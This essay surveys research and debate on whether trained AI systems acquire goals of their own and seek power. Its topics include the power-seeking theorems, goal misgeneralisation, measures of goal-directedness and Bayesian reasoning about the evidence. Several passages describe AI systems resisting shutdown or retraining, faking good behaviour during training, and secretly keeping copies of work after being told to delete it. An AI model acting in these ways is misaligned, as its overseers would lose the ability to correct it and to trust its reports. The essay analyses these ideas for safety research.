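Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, remove the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any decision procedure with settings that someone can change. One of their examples accepts an outcome such as shutdown if its setting is 1 and avoids it if the setting is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. It avoids shutdown in five of its six settings even though it isn't maximising anything. The result requires the procedure to be retargetable, meaning that for each setting that leads to shutdown, someone can find others that lead elsewhere. It therefore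 does not apply to a procedure that accepts shutdown under every setting.

Developers want training methods they can aim at many different tasks, so useful methods will probably be retargetable in this sense. The 2022 theorem is therefore more relevant to real AI than its predecessor, but it still treats every setting as equally important.

### Nobody draws goals at random

The power-seeking theorems describe what is optimal for most possible reward functions, but developers put a lot of effort into choosing a particular one. The theorems therefore don't establish how likely a trained agent is to seek power. If developers successfully train an agent to accept shutdown, it will do so even though shutdown was best for only a quarter of the alternatives. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one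 that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Alexander Turner, who was first author on both papers, later became much more critical of the theorems. One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning, which changes the numbers inside a system to strengthen whatever behaviour preceded a reward, does not necessarily produce a system that wants reward. Similarly, someone who learned good manners from praise need not spend her life seeking praise. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned of this in a footnote. Turner has since written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had thought of trained systems as reward maximisers. He still thinks better of the 2022 theorem, which might at least apply to realistic training.

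Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk) criticizes a related family of counting arguments. Roughly, the reasoning is that many hidden goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour during training, and there are few ways for it to be sincere, so training will probably produce a system that is faking. Turner thinks such counts don't support the conclusion, though he doesn't claim that faking is impossible. A commenter replied that the essay's version of the argument counts mathematical functions, and that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse that version.

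Turner is right to criticize anyone who uses the three-quarters figure as a forecast. The criticism is much weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't assume random goals. Carlsmith argues that if some of a strategically aware planner's objectives were already wrong, power would generally help it achieve those too. One could also reply to Turner that counting possible goals is a better guide to training errors than to developers' intentions, since developers choose the goal they aim for but not how training misses it. That reply is partly persuasive, but training errors aren't random either, and an agent that narrowly misses a harmless target may end up with another harmless goal.

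### Do random goals even favour power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, then applies ordinary decision theory. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, as the theorems suggest. But he also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which can count against plans for gaining power because they often leave a lot to chance.

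To illustrate the second bias, suppose an agent must choose one of three buttons. The first two each lead to a guaranteed outcome, and the third leads to a coin flip between two other outcomes. If the agent's values for all four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the coin flip is the best choice in 7/24 of draws, or about 29%, compared with one third if there were no bias. The coin flip is best less often because its value is an average of two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme than single outcomes.

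The same reasoning weakens the shutdown case. Suppose the agent can stay on, but chance decides whether it gets A, B or C. With uniform rewards, staying on then beats shutdown in only half of the draws, compared with three quarters when the agent can choose. More possible futures are an advantage to an agent that can choose between them, but a newly built system that people are watching may have little control over what happens next. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

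*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a fairly similar conclusion by a different argument. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says the claim often predicts little, because nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. It is hard to say, for instance, whether a laboratory or a newspaper gives its owner more power. The claim becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power. The argument would therefore be weaker for current systems than for the ones that worry people most.

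An agent may also want some power without wanting all of it. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes convergence as the idea that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and hence will pursue it. Whether an agent pursues power also depends on what else it cares about and what it could lose by trying. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power without always obliterating their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people in other countries. An AI system that cared a little about people might show similar restraint. But it might also have far less to fear from retaliation than a state does, in which case its restraint would depend on how much it cared.

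Philosophers have also questioned the logic of convergence. Bostrom's thesis is about what would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that any such thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a dangerous form of convergence.

Goal preservation is the most important item on Bostrom's list for anyone who plans to fix AI systems by retraining them. Gallow does find a bias towards it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If they are right, a perfectly rational agent could let its developers change its goals, but it might still prefer not to. A commenter on the paper expects developers to build AI systems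 with self-preserving preferences anyway, since humans are roughly like that, current systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. This resistance would come from preferences instilled by training, so no theorem about rationality can rule it out.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Given these objections, the argument depends heavily on its first premise, that training can produce goals nobody intended. Most obviously, developers might reward the wrong thing. Unintended goals can also arise through goal misgeneralisation, in which developers reward exactly what they want but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards during training.

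The standard demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained small game-playing agents, not language models, on CoinRun. In this simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same points.

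The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and ran skilfully to the far right, often missing the coin on the way. A merely incompetent agent would have fallen into a pit or run into a monster, but these agents kept their skills in the new levels and used them for something nobody had asked for.

When the researchers moved the coin in some of the training levels too, the agents made the mistake less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even when the coin's position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level, agents later found it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) tried to correct the mistake after the original training. Its agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without information about rewards there. The researchers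 report that this agent learned to pursue the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation is real, and in CoinRun people can fix it. Both remedies rely on showing the agent levels where the coin is not at the far right. Developers can easily think of moving the coin in a game with one coin and one wall. But an agent that handles a company's email might learn to do what its manager wants, or to do what gets its manager's approval, and the two goals could lead to the same behaviour for months. Its developers would have to suspect the difference before they could create examples in which the two goals call for different actions.

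The experiment supports the first premise and none of the others. An agent that likes running to the right has no use for money or extra computers, and the CoinRun agents gave no sign of planning to protect their goal from correction. Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown test the later premises more directly. The CoinRun agents' mistake was close to what their trainers wanted, which is mildly reassuring about mistakes in general. It was also easy to discover by moving the coin and watching, and the agent had no way of knowing that this was a test. An agent with situational awareness might know, and if it wanted to keep its goal, it would have a reason to get the coin.

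## Does success at long tasks show that a system has goals of its own?

Suppose an AI system spends a week building a piece of software, overcomes every obstacle and delivers what its user asked for. It might simply have been following an instruction, or it might be the kind of agent that the power-seeking argument describes, which would also overcome people's attempts to correct it. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how strongly such success suggests the second possibility.

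*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had expected goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

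He defines "wanting" by observable behavior, regardless of what is or isn't going on inside the system. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He adapts an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

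Soares links wanting to long tasks because no plan can cover everything in advance. He had earlier used the example of a reasoner doing biological experiments. A complete plan for 20 experiments with two possible results each would need instructions for over a million combinations of results. It is far more practical to look at each result as it arrives and then decide what to do next. The reasoner also has to keep aiming at the same target, because if it changed targets after every surprise, it would rarely reach the original one. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks in an unpredictable world will act as if it wants something.

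Soares also claims that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Early humans behaved roughly as if they wanted to spread their genes, but they wanted good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and their descendants invented birth control. If an AI system had the wrong target in the same way, people who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get around.

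He calls the first claim almost tautological, which is about right given how he defines wanting. The danger comes from the second claim, for which he says he gives even less argument. Watching an AI system finish a week-long project provides strong evidence that it is persistent, but very little evidence about what it would do if its instructions changed.

### A different prompt, a different aim

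Christiano replied that language models already met Soares's definition. If a user asks one how to achieve X, it suggests ways around the obstacles, and if it has tools it will often achieve X. But if the user asks for Y, it will apply the same skills to Y. The risk argument depends on a system having aims that people can't control or test for. Christiano thought Soares had shown that such systems want things in a weak sense, then drawn conclusions that only follow from a stronger one.

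After Codex adds an architecture diagram to a README, the user can ask it to remove the diagram. An agent that was only following the prompt would delete the diagram as competently as it had drawn it, while one with a persistent goal of having diagrams in READMEs would have a reason to argue, stall or keep a copy somewhere.

Christiano thought that AI systems could come to want things in the stronger sense. He considered a system that earned high reward in many different situations particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with it, and he expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent. He doubted that the tendency had much to do with long tasks. He also asked Soares to name a task that AI systems couldn't do until they wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be writing similar posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

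Another participant described how an AI system could finish a six-month project without any long-term aim. A person would rate each hour of its work by how useful it looks for the project, and training on those ratings might produce a system that aims only to do an hour's work that the rater will like. Companies complete long projects in much the same way, through employees trying to satisfy their managers. Someone objected, correctly, that the employees do want something, but a system that wants approval for this hour's work has much less use for money or power next year. However, the method might work considerably worse than training on final results, which would tempt developers to abandon it.

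Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thought the two sides were answering different questions. He regarded wanting as a spectrum. He said that the language models of 2023 already wanted things to some degree, especially when developers had connected them to a program that kept them working towards a goal, and that later systems would be further along. He thought the definition of wanting shouldn't include whether people can see and control what a system wants, which he considered a separate question. He expected things to go fairly well if people could still read and trust AI systems' reasoning when those systems became as capable as humans.

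That division of the problem is better than either of the original positions, because an observer can accept that success at long tasks brings wanting in the weak sense and still demand separate evidence that the wanting persists when the prompt changes.

The answer may change over time. One participant who sided with Christiano said that agents were controllable partly because people had built the programs that kept them on course and could read the models' intermediate goals. He conceded that this might change if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Since then, Bengio and colleagues found in the international report, improvements have come increasingly from later stages of training. Christiano's logical point still holds, but his observation that the aim follows the prompt was about 2023 models, and observers need to recheck it for each new kind of training.

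### Everything maximises something

A more basic objection in the same discussion is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a function that assigns each outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it. Such a function can always be constructed by giving 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Even a rock lying in a field maximises a function that gives 1 to lying there. If having a goal means only this, then everything has goals, and nobody can predict what a system will do from the fact that it has them.

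The objection defeats any argument that infers danger merely from the fact that some utility function fits a system's behavior. It is much weaker against Soares's definition, which requires a system to reach the same outcome despite obstacles. The rock doesn't meet that requirement, because it doesn't roll back if somebody moves it.

Chess programs are a harder case for Soares, who counts them as wanting to win in a limited way because a good one steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays. A commenter answered that the program would do nothing to stop him from turning over the board or refusing to move its pieces. If the program counts as wanting to win, knowing that a system wants something is little help in predicting how it will act outside its game. If it doesn't, a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything.

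Omohundro's imaginary chess robot tries to avoid being switched off, but an ordinary chess program doesn't, because its calculations cover only the board. A language-model agent can read about servers, budgets and its own developers, so it could treat more things as obstacles. But a system that can handle every delay and design fault in building a power station has not shown that it could overcome determined opponents. As another commenter argued, the risk argument also has to assume that the easiest way to learn to handle practical problems is to learn a general skill that also works against opponents. This is plausible for some kinds of training, but there is no proof of it for any.

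Goals can also be temporary. One participant compared some of her aims to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't. She added that a temporary goal would still persist through most obstacles while it was active. An AI system with such goals might cause trouble during a task but be fully correctable afterwards.

### A bet about novels

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems and later became critical of it, complained that Soares had offered no prediction that would distinguish his theory from others, and made his own predictions. Turner gave a 70% probability that by 1 December 2025 AI systems could write novels good enough to win at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which novel was which, or language models that agreed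 with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that systems that tool-like could do it by that date.

The date has passed, but scoring the first prediction requires judges to compare whole AI-written novels with a random sample from a bookstore, without knowing which are which. General impressions of how well AI writes are not enough. Novels are also a weaker test of Soares's reasoning than of his example. He had said that AI couldn't write a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing, but Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the earlier chapters with hints of it. An AI system that wrote a good novel would show that it can keep a long work consistent. But a novelist faces no opposition,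 so a successful year of running a small business would be a much better test of persistence in the face of surprises.

Nobody can score the second prediction, even with the comparison, because Turner never defined "tool-like" and said he didn't know how to define it in a way that Soares would accept. One commenter replied that defining it was almost the whole disagreement and would take real scientific progress. The commenter compared this to the difficulty of saying exactly what separates living from non-living matter. Turner suggested settling the bet by asking a sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and calling off the bet if the answer was unclear.

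Another commenter did propose a definition, under which a calculator is a tool because nobody can usefully describe it as preferring any state of the world outside its own calculation. If the calculator is part of a larger machine that pursues a goal, the larger machine is not a tool, but the calculator still is. On this view, GPT-4 could be tool-like while an agent built from it was not, so Turner and Soares could each have claimed to have won based on the same novel-writing system.

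### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with measurements. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An animal that presses the left of two levers to get food would count as an agent if it came to press the right one after somebody swapped the levers' effects. A clock that strikes at noon would not count, because it would go on striking at noon whatever the striking caused. The paper gives a procedure for finding agents from experimental data of this kind.

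*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, rather than a yes-or-no test. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. A system scores high if the hypothesis that it is pursuing a particular goal predicts its choices much better than random guessing would.

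Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction from the hypothesis that it wants the cheese, allowing for imperfect skill, is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score compares the average logarithm of the probability that each method of prediction gave to what the mouse did:

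- predicting from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because knowing where the cheese is would let us predict its movements just as well.

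This method avoids the trivial utility functions by letting the researcher restrict what a goal can be about. In the example, the hypothetical goal can depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese but not on which way it moves. However, the score then depends on what the researcher thought to include. If the mouse were seeking water that nobody had recorded, its score could be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative, because its text is its action.

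They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. As they replaced more of the agent's moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero, as it should. In a second experiment, they made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for its actual goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so the search found a narrower goal than the real one.

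That result and one of their theorems are both reasons to be careful about inferring goals from success. If an agent can affect next week only through what it does to tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. This helps with detection, because researchers needn't wait to see the final result. But an outcome the agent seems to be pursuing may be only a step towards something else, and the score doesn't distinguish a step from a final goal.

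It also can't distinguish between goals that happen to produce the same behaviour. Before anyone moved the coin, "get the coin" and "go right" would have explained the CoinRun agents' behaviour about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the approach of Kenton and colleagues, which is based on how behaviour changes when somebody intervenes, may be better at identifying the real goal. For a language-model agent, the intervention could be a new instruction halfway through a job.

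### Do models try as hard as they can?

Most measures of this type confuse trying with ability. An agent that fails to build a tall tower may not care about tall towers, or may be bad at building them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as

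(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model was given three to five blocks of unknown height and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to simulate the tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17.5 cm, and the model actually builds towers of 16.5 cm. The model then achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2.5 cm improvement over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by using them fully.

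In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added. The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without measuring again.

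Longer prompts did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and that order broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

These results are some evidence against treating ability and persistence as a single property. But Soares can reasonably reply that his claim is about long tasks, and that he would expect a model to fail at those if it doesn't measure five blocks twice even when it can. The models are also old by now, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept making up the results of their own actions.

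More importantly, Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and a model pursuing that aim would take too few measurements. A low score could therefore mean that a model had no strong aim, or that it had a competing aim from training. Christiano asked about aims that come from training, and a high score wouldn't answer his question either, since a model can fully pursue whatever goal its user gives it.

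Looking inside the model may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes look for how the agent represents its surroundings and what it plans to do several steps ahead. The researchers then check whether its actions make sense given that information. This would distinguish an agent that walks the wrong way because it has misjudged where the goal is from one that has located it correctly and goes elsewhere.

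### Do failures point in one direction?

An agent that competently pursued a wrong goal would make mistakes in a consistent direction, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of misaligned superintelligence assume this kind of consistency, which he called supercoherence. Humans are the smartest creatures, yet they are often inconsistent and self-defeating. In his survey, one group ranked various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

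Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into squared bias, which comes from being wrong in the same way every time, and variance, which comes from being wrong in different ways. They call the share of error from variance "error-incoherence", so a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0.

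In the coding experiments, each run passes or fails each of a series of tests. Suppose a model passes one test in 27 of 30 runs. Its average result is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 90% of its error. If the model passed in only 3 runs, variance would make up 10%. For any single pass-fail test, variance's share of the error equals the pass rate. High error-incoherence can therefore just mean that a model usually succeeds and occasionally fails.

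The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Errors were still more scattered in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

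The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat more scattered ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

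*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong user RobertM, argues that the experiments can't support this conclusion. His main complaint is that error-incoherence is a share, not an amount. A superhuman system that almost never erred could have a share near 1, which should reassure nobody. A system hiding its aims would also behave well while people measured it, so its few errors could look like harmless slips. A separate post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, likewise argues that the experiments are consistent with other conclusions.

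A reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" had confused readers, that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and that the study had measured only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* called this measure "incoherence" in its ICLR conference version and "error-incoherence" in the revised version. Sohl-Dickstein defended the general approach. He expects measured trends in different kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

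The most persuasive defence came from a commenter on RobertM's post, who argued that if AI systems tended to become very capable while pursuing the wrong goal, their failures should be consistent, because a capable agent knows what serves its goal and does it. Scattered failures are some evidence against that tendency, though he called the evidence extremely weak. A system that behaves in scattered ways can still be dangerous. Another commenter observed that Google is probably less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees, and it is certainly more powerful.

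The choice of tasks limits the study further. Hägele and colleagues needed questions with known right answers, and they believe none of their tasks involved a meaningfully wrong training objective. The experiments could therefore hardly have found models faithfully pursuing a mistaken reward. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink while this one remained.

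## How much should one observation change an observer's mind?

Experiments like these can make it more or less likely that AI systems have goals of their own, but they rarely settle the question. An observer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to change her mind. She needs to know how likely she thought the claim was before the observation, how likely the observation would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

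Consider the claim that current training methods give AI systems persistent goals of their own. Suppose researchers give an agent several unrelated jobs and, halfway through each one, tell it to delete everything it has made. In most of the jobs, the agent secretly keeps a copy. If the claim is true, the probability of this result is, say, 0.6 rather than higher, because a system could have goals that don't involve keeping files. If the claim is false, the probability is still 0.2, because an agent might lose track of its instructions or imitate a disobedient robot from its training text. All the numbers in this example are invented.

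### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. An undecided observer who gives the claim 50% has odds of 1:1. A sceptic who gives it 2% has odds of 2:98, or 1:49. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.6/0.2 = 3. Bayes' theorem then says

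new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The undecided observer moves to odds of 3:1, or 75%. The sceptic moves to 3:49, or about 6%. Her probability rises by only about four percentage points, but she has given the evidence as much weight as the undecided observer did, because both tripled their odds.

If other researchers see the same thing in independent tests, each result multiplies the odds by 3 again.

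| Independent observations | Undecided observer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 90% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 62% |

The two observers differ most after two observations, even though they agree on what each observation means. With enough further observations, both would become almost certain.

*Absence of Evidence* likewise defines evidence for a hypothesis as an observation that is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. A correct prediction may therefore be very weak evidence. Suppose an agent finishes a week-long software project, and an observer thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.06, which moves the undecided observer from 50% to 51%. Soares and Christiano's disagreement about long tasks is largely about the size of this ratio.

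Vivid events can also have small ratios. *Against learning from dramatic events* describes someone who thought there was a 20% chance per decade of a pandemic starting with a laboratory leak. With plausible numbers, proof that COVID began that way should raise her estimate to only 27.5%, and proof that it didn't should leave it at 19–20%. The changes are small because she already knew that laboratories sometimes leak. Similarly, an observer who already expected some agents to disobey instructions shouldn't change her mind much when one makes headlines for doing so.

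### When several reports share a cause

The table applies only to independent observations, meaning that if an observer already knew whether the claim was true, one result would not help her predict the next. Reports about AI are often not independent. Three research groups might test the same model, use the same imaginary company in their tests, or build on one another's code.

Suppose the three tests have so much in common that they usually give the same result. The probability that all three show hidden copying might be 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Their combined likelihood ratio is then 5 instead of 27, so the undecided observer reaches 83% instead of 96%, and the sceptic about 9% instead of 36%. Ten newspaper articles about one experiment add no evidence beyond the experiment itself, unless the journalists checked something new.

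Too much agreement between results can be a reason to doubt the test. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, discuss inspectors who look for radioactive residue in a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence. If the inspectors found it everywhere, they would start to suspect that their instruments were responding to something else, such as local geology. Similarly, if every language model secretly kept copies, including tiny ones that can barely follow instructions, the most likely explanation would be a badly written test.

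### When nothing happens

If seeing the agent keep hidden copies raises an observer's probability that the claim is true, not seeing it do so must lower that probability. The chance of seeing no hidden copies is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so this observation halves the odds. The undecided observer's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%, and the sceptic's probability drops from 2% to about 1%.

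Before the test, the undecided observer thinks the chance of hidden copying is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Her average belief after the test is therefore

0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33⅓% = 50%,

which is where she started. This is true of any test. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. An evil life proved that a woman was a witch, and so did a good life, because witches pretend to be virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, that proved her guilt, and if she wasn't afraid, that proved it too. Anyone who heard about only one trial might have found the reasoning convincing.

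Observers can easily make the same mistake about AI in either direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls a worried researcher saying that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Carlsmith replies that evidence doesn't work that way. A sceptic makes the corresponding mistake if she treats an agent's failures as proof that it has no goals and its successes as proof that it is a well-made tool.

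The more strongly someone expected an event, the more its absence should count against their view. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more advanced arms. One theory gives a 2% chance of this with each new weapon, and the other gives none. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear strike multiply the odds in favour of the first theory by 0.98³, or about 0.94, so its probability falls only from 50% to 48.5%. The same three deliveries would count much more against a theory that gave a 90% chance each time, multiplying its odds by 0.1³, or one thousandth. Similarly, a year without an AI disaster counts heavily against someone who predicted one within the year, but hardly at all against someone who thought there was a small chance of it.

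### Worry that an observer can see coming

An observer's expected change has to be zero, but she may still know which way she will probably move. Carlsmith describes someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She has an 80% chance of becoming more worried, balanced by a 20% chance of becoming much less worried.

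A sceptic whose probability is 2% can't consistently expect it to rise a lot. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x times. If the sceptic thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 4%, her average future belief would be at least 2.4%, which is more than her current 2%. By the same rule, she can give at most a 4% chance to ever reaching 50%. If she suspects that next year's agents will make her much more worried, she should raise her estimate now.

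Carlsmith found this kind of mistake in his own work. His 2021 estimates of 5% for catastrophe and 65% for the necessary systems becoming possible imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive. He realised that he would give a higher probability if he were looking at such machines, so his 5% had been too low. Anyone who plans to start worrying when agentic AI arrives can check her current estimate the same way, by multiplying the chance of catastrophe she expects to give then by the chance that it arrives.

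Some people should expect their worry to rise slowly for a while and then fall. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If she reaches the place where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall and sees no sign, she knows there is a waterfall, and her risk rises to 10%. She expected this rise and still expects to survive. An observer who thinks powerful agents are likely but probably harmless is in a similar position as they arrive. If the traveller's estimate jumps to 50% instead, she has either learned something else or misjudged the risk earlier.

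It is hard to say how often such changes should happen. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that they should happen often, but a commenter points out that the frequency depends on how evidence arrives. Someone might give a 50% chance to a catastrophe that, if it comes, is equally likely to strike in any week of the next ten years. Each quiet week would lower her estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and she would make a large update only if the catastrophe happened.

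### When observers disagree about what the evidence means

So far, the undecided observer and the sceptic have agreed on the likelihoods. Suppose instead that the sceptic thinks hidden copying is just imitation of science fiction, and equally probable whether or not the system has goals. Her likelihood ratio is then 1, so she stays at 2% however many times researchers see such copying, while the undecided observer moves towards certainty.

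*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence without either being irrational. Suppose an agent passes every test for hidden copying, and one observer is reassured. Another thinks a system with secret goals would be careful to behave perfectly and would pass with probability 0.95, while a system without them would sometimes slip up and pass with probability only 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, so a pass raises her estimate that the system has secret goals from 50% to 54%.

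But if a pass makes secret goals more likely, a failure has to make them less likely, and by her numbers it should lower her estimate to 20%. If she would also treat a failure as alarming, she is making the same mistake as the witches' accusers, who counted either result as evidence of guilt.

Such disagreements may persist even if two people see the same endless series of informative signals. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tiny amount of uncertainty about what the signals mean can be enough to leave the two with substantially different beliefs forever. The standard result that they will end up agreeing assumes that they know how likely each signal is in each case and that neither has ruled out the truth.

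Suppose an undecided observer and a sceptic both expect hidden copying in about 60% of tests if AI systems have goals and 20% if they don't, but each allows a small chance that these figures are wrong. After thousands of tests, the rate settles at 40%. The undecided observer thinks the likeliest explanation is that systems have goals and the tests miss some of them. The sceptic thinks it likelier that systems have no goals and imitate fiction more than she had realised. They now agree that about 40% of future tests will show hidden copying, so more tests of the same kind can't resolve their disagreement. They need a different test, such as one that compares models trained with and without science fiction.

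*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an extreme case from the same research, in which each person knows that whenever she finds a series of signals informative, the other finds it uninformative. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people give to very unexpected rates, and that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate.

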